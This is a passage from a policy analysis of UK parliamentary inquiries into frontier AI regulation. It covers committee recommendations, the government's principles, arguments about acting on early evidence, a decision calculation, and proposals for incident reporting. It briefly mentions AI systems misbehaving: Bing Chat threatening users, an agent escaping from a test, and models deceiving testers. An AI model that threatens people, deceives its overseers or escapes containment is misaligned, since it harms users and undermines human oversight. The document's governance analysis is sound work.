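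A much smaller recommendation, about conflicts of interest, was more successful. Ian Hogarth had invested extensively in AI companies before he took charge of the government's taskforce in 2023, and had agreed to sell some of those holdings. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee saw no suggestion that these investments were linked to changes in policy. But the government had set no deadline for publicly confirming that the sales were complete, and had published too little about the other safeguards. The peers asked for more information about such arrangements in future, and for a public statement within six months of each appointment.

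The government's disclosures about Matt Clifford's interests in 2025 were close to what the peers had requested, though ministers may have made them for other reasons. The disclosures cost very little, needed no legislation and required no company to cooperate. They didn't settle the matter, since MPs had to ask for the assessment behind Clifford's later arrangement at ARIA.

### Guardrails for growth

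The Commons report of November 2026, *Guardrails for growth*, begins with the economic argument that safety rules would help growth. Britain will benefit from AI only if people trust it enough to use it widely, and recent incidents have damaged that trust. The argument is politically useful because ministers often treat safety and growth as competing aims.

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee supported some parts of this argument better than others. For the benefits, it used an OECD estimate that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth. It converted this to "up to £38 billion" of extra output a year, and an economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years.

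Both sums come from the top of the OECD's range. If 1.3% of the economy is £38 billion, the whole economy is about £2.9 trillion, and 0.4% of it is about £12 billion. Over ten years, growth 0.4 percentage points faster would make the economy about £120 billion larger. The committee's "up to" is accurate, but a minister who quotes the figure will probably leave those words out. The committee could have written "£12 billion to £38 billion" instead.

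The opening paragraphs make the claim about trust without a footnote. A survey that asked the same questions before and after the summer's incidents would have been good evidence, as would data on companies that had postponed using AI.

The committee claimed that frontier AI is advancing faster than people's ability to manage its risks, and cited four passages from its hearings as evidence. All four came between questions 6 and 23, so they were probably from the opening panel of researchers. The committee could also have cited AISI's finding that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had doubled every five months, which would have supported the part of the claim about AI's progress. The ability to manage risks is harder to measure because there is no agreed scale for it.

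The other sources in these paragraphs are a mixture of official estimates and expert testimony: a government assessment of AI and the labour market, an April 2026 hearing on AI and the workforce, and a speech by the head of MI5. The committee reported 36 days after its first hearing, so it had little time to commission other evidence.

The committee recommended five approaches and thought none of them would be enough alone:

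- targeted laws and regulations for known risks
- a legal duty on developers to prevent harm
- a framework of digital rights, with remedies for people whose rights are infringed
- criminal penalties for misusing models to cause harm
- international cooperation, including a convention on AI safety.

The committee asked the government for a strategy to explain how existing and new laws would fit together. With targeted rules, Parliament has to identify a risk before the law covers it. A general duty would also cover risks that nobody had listed, but developers and courts would have to work out what the duty required. Technical evidence would matter before Parliament passes a targeted rule, while under a general duty it would matter after an accident, in a dispute over whether the developer did enough.

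The government's reply is due in mid-January 2027, but it may be late. The government missed the two-month deadline for replying to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' report on AI, which was published on 14 September 2026.

The prime minister announced four principles for AI on 30 November, twelve days after the Commons committee published its report. The Prime Minister's Office presented them as the basis for an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", and did not mention the committee. Comparing the principles with the ten gaps gives an early indication of what the government might accept.

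| Gap the committee identified | Closest commitment on 30 November |
|---|---|
| Definitions of harm and acceptable risk | None |
| Legal powers of access to models | An offer of evaluation by AISI, which companies can decline |
| Independent verification of safety claims | Independent experts can check how developers manage risks |
| Controls on training, containment and use inside companies | People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in |
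| Evidence of safety before release | A request that companies be transparent |
| Compulsory incident reporting | Developers report incidents quickly, with no mention of compulsion |
| Powers to restrict or halt a model | None |
| Safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | AI stays out of the hands of bad actors |
| Liability and redress | None |
| Protection for whistleblowers | None |

Six of the ten gaps have some counterpart, but none of the counterparts gives the British state a new legal power over a developer. The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require essential services, data centres and managed IT providers to report serious cyber attacks within 24 hours. This would cover a hospital attacked by an AI agent, but it would not require an AI company to report that its agent had escaped from a test.

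The entry on irreversible release continues an argument from the Lords inquiry. Viscount Camrose, then the AI minister, told the peers that the government would be very much in favour of open models if it could freeze them in their current state, but worried about what later models would give malicious users. The peers asked for a rapid review of the security risks and for rules that did not stifle low-risk open developers. By 2026 the models had improved, as Camrose had feared, and the Commons committee still considered the safeguards insufficient.

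The committee's chair asked the prime minister whether the companies would accept his principles. According to Byrne, Burnham answered that he had spoken to leading developers, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry thought intervention was needed. This is encouraging, but it is second-hand, and a developer can support intervention in general while opposing a power to halt its own model.

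### Being cited and having an effect

*Selective Influence* (2011), by Meg Russell and Meghan Benton of University College London, examined how often governments do what committees recommend. Russell and Benton classified the recommendations of seven Commons committees between 1997 and 2010 by the size of the change they called for, compared them with the government's replies and later actions, and conducted interviews. Governments accepted around 40% of recommendations and implemented a similar proportion. About a third of the recommendations that called for significant policy changes succeeded.

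If the ten gaps were typical of such recommendations, the government would eventually act on about three of them. This estimate is only a starting point, because the data are old, AI policy is changing unusually fast, and closing a gap such as liability could require several separate laws.

The figures also don't prove that committees caused the changes, because a committee might recommend something that ministers already intended to do. But counting accepted recommendations leaves out indirect influence. Officials who expect a committee to question them may prepare more carefully, or drop a plan they could not defend. Russell and Benton thought these indirect effects could matter more than the recommendations themselves.

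The effect of a single piece of evidence is even harder to trace. The Lords committee cited the Royal Statistical Society in footnotes to three of its twelve forecasts, but the executive summary does not mention the £10 million evaluation centre the society had asked for. The society may have had some influence on the call for common auditing methods, but the Turing had also recommended compulsory audits and standards for language models, and Bean and colleagues had suggested a market for outside auditors. The committee would probably have made the same recommendation if any one of these three similar proposals had been missing.

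By contrast, no footnotes in the chapter on trends cite BCS, although its forecast closely resembles the committee's. The committee may have read the submission but cited other sources, or it may have reached the same view without it.

The clearest case of influence in the Lords report came from a company. Ben Brooks of Stability AI asked the government to make "open innovation and competition in AI an explicit policy objective". The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee quoted this, and six paragraphs later recommended that the government "make market competition an explicit policy objective". The committee had noted that contributors' interests partly shaped their arguments. It kept the public-interest goal of competition but dropped the reference to open innovation, which would have favoured Stability AI's kind of business, and added that ministers should not back open models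 at the expense of closed ones.

Brooks's request was short, specific and understandable without technical knowledge. Epoch's cost estimate was more informative but did not suggest an obvious action. The executive summary recommends exploring whether Britain should build its own language model but gives no cost, though the cost of training clearly matters to that decision. The figure might have been used there if an analyst had written "a British model at the frontier would cost at least $600 million by 2026".

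The prime minister's statement shows how several causes can overlap. Byrne told Burnham that its four principles echoed many of those in the committee's report, and the two sets are similar. But Burnham attributed the statement to AISI and to conversations with AI companies and other leaders. In September, before the committee held its first hearing, he had committed to putting AI at the top of the G20 agenda. The Department for Work and Pensions had also recently suffered a cyber attack that the government suspected AI tools had made possible. More AI-assisted attacks were reported to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined.

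The committee may have made it easier for Burnham to act, since it had already shown that MPs from three parties supported stronger rules. But the evidence he read aloud came from AISI, whose directors had written to him (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). AISI had also given evidence to the committee on 13 October, in the last panel of the day, according to the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee.

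## Early evidence and rigorous measurement

AISI's letter to the prime minister warned about AI without offering proof. In a passage that Byrne published, the institute's directors wrote that they believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They also saw "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that these would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham announced his four principles the next day.

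Waiting for better evidence would have had a drawback, because careful measurement takes months and models change within months. When the results of the laboratory trial with 153 novices came out, developers had already released newer models. A parliament that waits may therefore get an excellent measurement of a model that few people still use. Acting on early evidence is also risky, because laws last for years and a mistake may stay in force for decades. Britain's main law against hacking, for example, dates from 1990.

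### How long the committees took

The Lords committee published its report 150 days after its deadline for written evidence, and the House debated the report 443 days after that deadline. The Lords committee took 143 days from its first hearing to its report, while the Commons committee took 36 days from its first hearing to its first report.

However, the committee had already begun hearing evidence on AI and the workforce in April 2026, under its earlier name, the Business and Trade Committee, when its members questioned two computer scientists, Neil Lawrence and Dame Wendy Hall. It ended those hearings with ministers in July, according to the transcript of the committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). Six of the seven MPs at the July hearing were still members when the committee agreed its November report, which cites the April evidence. Counting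 from April, the work took about seven months.

The faster the thing being measured changes, the more outdated a measurement becomes during a delay. AISI found that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every five months. At that rate, the true figure would be 18% higher than the submitted one after 36 days, almost twice as high after 150 days, and more than seven times as high after 443 days.

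About two-thirds of the 443 days came after the peers had finished their report. They wrote of "a short window to steer the UK towards a positive outcome", then waited 293 days for a debate. By then the government had changed, and the clerk who supported the committee moved to another committee in the week of the debate, according to Hansard. Faster hearings would have done little to prevent this.

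The slower inquiry was much broader. The peers could compare forecasts from bodies that disagreed, and anybody could contribute. The MPs relied more heavily on a few witnesses, but published in time for ministers to read the report before announcing their principles. OpenAI published its pretraining loss figures four days after the MPs' report, and METR published its analysis of them two days later. The MPs therefore missed both, though if they had waited, they would probably have missed other evidence published later still.

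### The argument against a high standard of proof

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that demanding strong evidence before acting can do harm. They accept that policy needs evidence, but object to postponing all rules until the evidence meets a very high standard, because they think the available evidence is biased towards doing nothing.

Their first premise is that companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to release. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat, a web-browsing assistant, sometimes became aggressive and threatened users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes, so other developers could not learn from its mistakes.

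Some harms are much easier to measure than others. Developers can train a model not to insult a group of people and easily check that it no longer does. The same model may still associate the group with worse jobs or character traits, which is harder to detect. Casper and colleagues add that many benchmarks meant to measure harmlessness mostly reflect a model's general ability.

A disaster that has never happened leaves no record. The space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it broke apart in 1986, and Casper and colleagues think these successes led engineers to neglect warnings. Nine successes are weak evidence of safety, because a shuttle with a 28% chance of disaster on each flight would still get through nine flights about one time in twenty.

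Part of Casper and colleagues' argument rests on who does the research. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were all among the twenty organisations with the most papers at the 2023 NeurIPS conference, one of the main meetings for AI research. Casper and colleagues also cite a study of 100 influential machine learning papers, which found that values related to technical performance appeared far more often than ethical principles or users' rights.

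Finally, they argue that industries have used calls for more evidence to delay rules on tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence".

The premise about companies' control of evidence has become stronger since 2025, as Anthropic's redaction of METR's report illustrates. The historical premise is weaker because all four examples are dangers that turned out to be real. They cannot show how often a demand for more evidence prevented a pointless rule, and estimating that would require counting false alarms as well.

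### What a lack of evidence can justify

Casper and colleagues distinguish between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, and process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that scientific uncertainty can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to pass process rules sooner, because these can produce the missing evidence.

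They list fifteen aims for such rules, including registering the most advanced models, independent risk assessments, protection for whistleblowers and reports of serious incidents. By their count, the UK met only one in February 2025, by having a government AI institute, while the European Union fully met nine and partly met five more. At least three of the UK's unmet aims were still among the Commons committee's ten gaps in November 2026: independent verification, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

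A duty to keep records could also correct a bad incentive. Lawyers advise companies to be careful about describing dangers in writing, since an opponent could use the document in court, so a company that records its worries may be worse off than one that does not. If every developer had to keep the same records and courts could compare them, a company would find it harder to defend leaving out the dangers.

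Casper and colleagues call the risk of unnecessary paperwork from registration "practically negligible", but do not estimate the burden. Their judgement is plausible for a form that asks how much computing power a developer used, but less convincing for an independent risk assessment, which might take skilled people weeks. They say the largest developers have already committed to the most burdensome measures, but this does not help a smaller company that has made no such commitment.

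### The case for waiting

Casper and colleagues quote several opponents of early rules. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants lawmakers to keep existing rules until they understand the "marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems". Marginal risk means the danger that AI adds to what people could already do. Congresswoman Zoe Lofgren and others made a similar objection to SB 1047, a California safety bill, writing that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science".

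The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider it meaningless to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from artificial general intelligence, because there are no past data to calibrate the estimate.

A premature rule can also make a mistake permanent. For example, if a law sets a fixed threshold for training compute, a rule meant for a few very large companies will soon apply to many smaller ones. Kanishka Narayan has told a parliamentary committee that static regulation may not suit AI, and pointed to the government's AI Growth Lab as an alternative (UK Parliament).

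Smaller companies would find the same duty harder to afford. A £2 million assessment would take 0.02% of annual revenue at a company earning £10 billion, but 20% at one earning £10 million. Large companies might even welcome a rule that kept smaller rivals out, which was part of the peers' worry about regulatory capture. ITPro reported that the Lords committee also feared too much caution would make Britain miss an "AI goldrush".

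Some of these advocates have interests of their own. Casado's firm invests in technology companies. In a 2024 article, seventeen researchers called for policy based on science and evidence. Casper and colleagues also criticise this article, because five of the seventeen had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect, including Meta. Failing to disclose these ties was serious, but it does not make the article's argument wrong.

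The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The seventeen researchers asked for a high standard of evidence only before "highly committal policy", and Casper and colleagues also accept that uncertainty can justify delaying a ban. The main disagreement is about how much commitment a process rule involves and whether it tends to lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues answer that if it did, it would be because the new information had persuaded policymakers.

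### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report, an assessment by 96 experts that governments commissioned at the 2023 summit, describes an "evidence dilemma". Its 2025 edition warned that early measures based on limited evidence might prove ineffective or unnecessary. But waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared, or even make the risk impossible to reduce, for example if AI abilities suddenly improved by a large amount.

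That edition also separated risks by the evidence for them. Scams, child abuse images, biased decisions and violations of privacy had already caused clear harm. The evidence for AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control was growing but incomplete. Some experts thought societal harm from this second group was decades away, while others thought it could come within months. The dilemma therefore applies mainly to the second group, though a legislature may still need evidence about which rules would reduce the harms in the first.

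Newsom asked for expert advice after the veto. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) responded with a wider definition of evidence that includes simulations, deliberate attempts to make a system fail, and comparisons with earlier technologies, as well as observed harm. They point out that people can reliably predict the damage from a nuclear weapon without watching one explode. Predicting harm from AI is harder, because nobody has a theory of what the next model will do that is comparable to physicists' well-tested theory of nuclear explosions.

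Like Casado, they want policymakers to concentrate on marginal risk. But they conclude that incomplete evidence is a reason to use policy to collect more. They also argue from the history of the internet that early technical choices can persist long after their risks become clear. Both sides can use this argument, because if early choices are hard to undo, a government has reason to influence them soon but also to fear that its own early mistakes will last.

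The report's own history shows how quickly evidence can change. The draft came out in March 2025 and the final version in June. Anthropic had written in February that its next model might well need stronger safeguards against helping people make weapons. By May it had added them to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The final version described the evidence for such risks as having grown since the draft.

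### A calculation about waiting

A simple calculation can show what the two sides disagree about. Suppose a government can either adopt a rule against a possible danger now or wait for a perfect test of whether the danger is real.

- c is the cost of the rule.
- p is the probability that the danger is real.
- H is the harm it would cause.
- q is the chance that a real danger strikes before the test is finished.

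If the government acts now, it pays c whether or not the danger is real, and the rule prevents the harm. If it waits, it pays for the rule only if the danger proves real, but it may suffer the harm first:

cost of acting now = c

expected cost of waiting = p × (q × H + c)

Waiting is better if the expected harm during the wait, q·p·H, is less than the expected saving from not imposing a useless rule, (1 − p)·c.

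If p = 0.2, c = £1 billion and H = £50 billion, the expected harm from waiting is £10 billion multiplied by q and the expected saving is £0.8 billion, so they are equal at q = 0.08. Waiting costs £0.7 billion on average if a real danger has a 5% chance of striking during the wait, and £1.4 billion if the chance is 12%, compared with £1 billion for acting immediately.

Expressing q as a length of time makes it easier to discuss. If a real danger had a 10% chance of striking each year, q would reach 8% after about nine and a half months. A delay of 150 days, like the one between the Lords deadline and report, would give a q of about 4%, so waiting would be worthwhile. A delay of 443 days would give about 12%, so acting at once would be better. Only the delay added by the test should count, since a law takes time to pass either way.

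### Imperfect tests, reversible rules and disputed odds

Real tests are imperfect. Suppose the test misses 5% of real dangers, which later strike, and raises a false alarm about 10% of imaginary ones. The switch from waiting to acting then comes at a q of only about 2.4%. At the same false-alarm rate, a test that misses more than about 7% of real dangers is never worth waiting for.

Few tests of AI are that good. The trial with 153 novices had about a 70% chance of missing a doubling of their success rate. Assuming a 5% false-alarm rate, someone who thought such an effect was 20% likely before the trial should lower that only to about 16% after a statistically insignificant result.

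Rules are also imperfect, which strengthens the case for waiting. If the rule would prevent only half of the expected harm, the switch from waiting to acting comes at a q of 16% instead of 8%. The objection that early rules tend to be ineffective rests on this point, and it is probably stronger than the complaint that the risks are hypothetical.

Acting early is more attractive if a government can easily repeal the rule. Suppose that repealing it once the test had found no danger would limit the loss to a quarter of the rule's cost. The switch to acting early would then come at a q of 2%, or after about ten weeks at a 10% annual risk. An expiry date in the law would make repeal more likely, because Parliament would have to vote to keep the rule. Even after repeal, companies might not recover money they had spent or revive products they had dropped.

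The hardest number to agree on is p, since researchers disagree even about what the risks are, as Rough noted. With the original costs and a perfect test, the results for different values of p are:

| Probability that the danger is real (p) | Waiting is better if q is below | Longest worthwhile wait, at a 10% annual risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 38% | About four and a half years |
| 10% | 18% | Nearly two years |
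| 20% | 8% | Nine and a half months |
| 50% | 2% | Ten weeks |

People can agree on what to do without agreeing on p. If q is 8%, acting is better whenever p is above 20%, so two experts who put p at 30% and 90% should both support the rule. A committee could therefore ask witnesses whether they think p is above or below the threshold at which the decision changes, which is easier to answer than a question about its exact value.

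Narayanan and Kapoor would object to putting a number on some of these risks, but a government that waits is still implicitly treating the expected harm as small enough to accept. The calculation is most useful for finding which assumption causes a disagreement. It cannot produce the right answer from invented numbers, and £50 billion poorly describes a disaster in which many people die.

### Ranges, scores and later corrections

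Analysts can make early evidence safer to use by stating how sure they are. Readers of the Lords report could not tell whether Epoch gave its cost range a 50% or a 90% chance of containing the true figure. AISI wrote in its letter that it was "highly uncertain", which is honest but could mean a probability of 20% or of 60%.

Committees could learn whose probabilities to trust by scoring forecasts over time, but they have hardly tried this. Scoring works badly for rare disasters. If one forecaster puts the annual chance of a catastrophe at 1% and another at 5%, the chance of none in the next five years is 95% under the first forecast and 77% under the second, so five years without one would be little help in choosing between them. Forecasts of intermediate events, such as the date when a model first passes a particular hacking test, would give useful scores much sooner.

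A submission could also include a date after which readers should no longer rely on it, and its author could send a dated supplement when the figures change, though this is difficult once an inquiry has closed. Peers who debated the Lords report in November 2024 still had Epoch's figures from 2023, although Cottier and colleagues had since published a much more detailed study of training costs.

The 2026 inquiry should make such corrections easier, because it will stay open when individual pieces of work end. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee promised to track its recommendations and return to unanswered questions. It has published only one report so far, so there is little record to judge. Staff will also need to notice when an old figure is no longer right.

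Interim reports are a more familiar solution. In an earlier inquiry into the governance of AI, MPs published an interim report in August 2023 and a final one in May 2024, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*. The interim report gave ministers some conclusions before the November 2023 summit.

The final report asked the next government to review its approach to AI regulation every quarter and lay the results before Parliament. Each review would summarise technical developments relevant to the criteria for legislating, according to Computer Weekly. This is a good proposal because ministers would have to choose the criteria before they knew the results. The government at the time had already written that voluntary measures would probably be "incommensurate to the risk" from the most advanced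 models, but it wanted to wait for the right time to legislate, which nobody else could identify without published criteria.

### Scientific panels and the NeurIPS proposal

Committees could save time by drawing on a standing panel that reviews the evidence for all of them. The International AI Safety Report already partly serves this purpose for Parliament. On 29 January 2025 the science secretary, Kyle (2025), sent the final version to Dame Chi Onwurah. Her committee could then use a review by 96 experts without commissioning one.

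In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) separates three tasks: producing evidence, synthesising it, and forming a consensus among scientists on what it means. Bommasani, who also worked on the California report and the 2024 article, thinks that many people produce evidence and that the International AI Safety Report synthesises it well, but that nobody had an established process for forming consensus.

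The proposal is for NeurIPS to take on the job. More than 16,000 people attended the conference in person in 2024, and it has a strong reputation among scientists. Bommasani considers the international AI summits too political for the job. The American vice president spoke about the full range of AI risks at the 2023 summit, but her successor told the 2025 summit that he had come to talk about opportunity instead of safety.

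The template is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations set up in 1988. Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a bureau selects authors to cover a range of disciplines and countries. The authors seek agreement through repeated discussion, without voting. Where they cannot agree, they describe the uncertainty in standard phrases tied to numerical probabilities, and they can publish alternative interpretations and dissenting comments. A committee that reads "likely" in an IPCC report can look up the probability it stands for, which readers of the Lords forecasts could not do.

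The IPCC has produced six main assessments in 37 years, a pace that would be far too slow for AI. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubled every five months, it would grow about 4,000-fold over a five-year gap between assessments. An annual conference could keep up better, but the length would still grow about fivefold between meetings. A consensus on which tests are reliable would probably last longer than one on what current models can do.

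NeurIPS also has a serious conflict of interest. Bommasani acknowledges that the conference depends heavily on industry funding and that industry is well represented among its attendees and leaders, but thinks NeurIPS can manage this conflict much as it manages conflicts in reviewing papers. That comparison is not very reassuring, because a conference can stop researchers from reviewing a colleague's paper, but a large share of its members could benefit from weaker regulation. Casper and colleagues cite NeurIPS as an example of industry's influence over the evidence. If NeurIPS tried the idea, it could publish every participant's funding and report the views of industry and non-industry researchers separately, so that readers could see whether they differed.

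After Bommasani wrote the proposal, the United Nations created its own scientific panel on AI, partly inspired by the IPCC. In 2025, Bommasani thought that the panel's function was still unclear and that American opposition might endanger it.

### Rules that produce evidence

Evidence-generating policy is meant to give analysts information that companies keep to themselves, which none of these remedies does. It consists of rules, such as a duty to report incidents, designed to produce the information needed for later decisions.

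The waiting calculation gives a rough idea of what such rules might be worth. Suppose a government has decided to wait a year for a perfect test. Using the same figures, and a 10% annual risk if the danger is real, a rule that produced the answer three months earlier would reduce the expected harm by about £240 million. The rule would be worth having if it cost less than that, even if it prevented no harm directly.

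Bommasani and colleagues recommend a system for reporting harmful events after a model's release, because even very good safety policies cannot prevent every accident. Existing regulators might be able to handle many of the reported problems, and the reports would also show where those regulators lack the power to act. California adopted part of this approach in September 2025 with SB 53, which requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state.

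Britain still has no such duty, which is one of the ten gaps that the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified.

Before Parliament could require developers to report incidents, someone would have to define an incident. If the definition covered all deceptive behaviour, which is one of the Commons committee's examples, a developer might have to report thousands of minor cases in which a model misled a tester. Under a narrower definition, the developer might not have to report an agent that tried to escape from a test and failed. Reports of such near misses are especially valuable for understanding dangers that have not yet caused harm.

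Analysts also need to know how much people use the systems. If developers report 10 incidents in a million agent tasks one year and 30 in six million the next, the number has tripled but the rate has halved. The same problem affects the prime minister's statistic about the sharp rise in reports of AI-assisted cyber attacks in November. Attacks may have become much more common, but victims may also have become better at recognising AI or more willing to report it. A reporting rule that required figures for total use and kept its definitions stable would help analysts distinguish these explanations.
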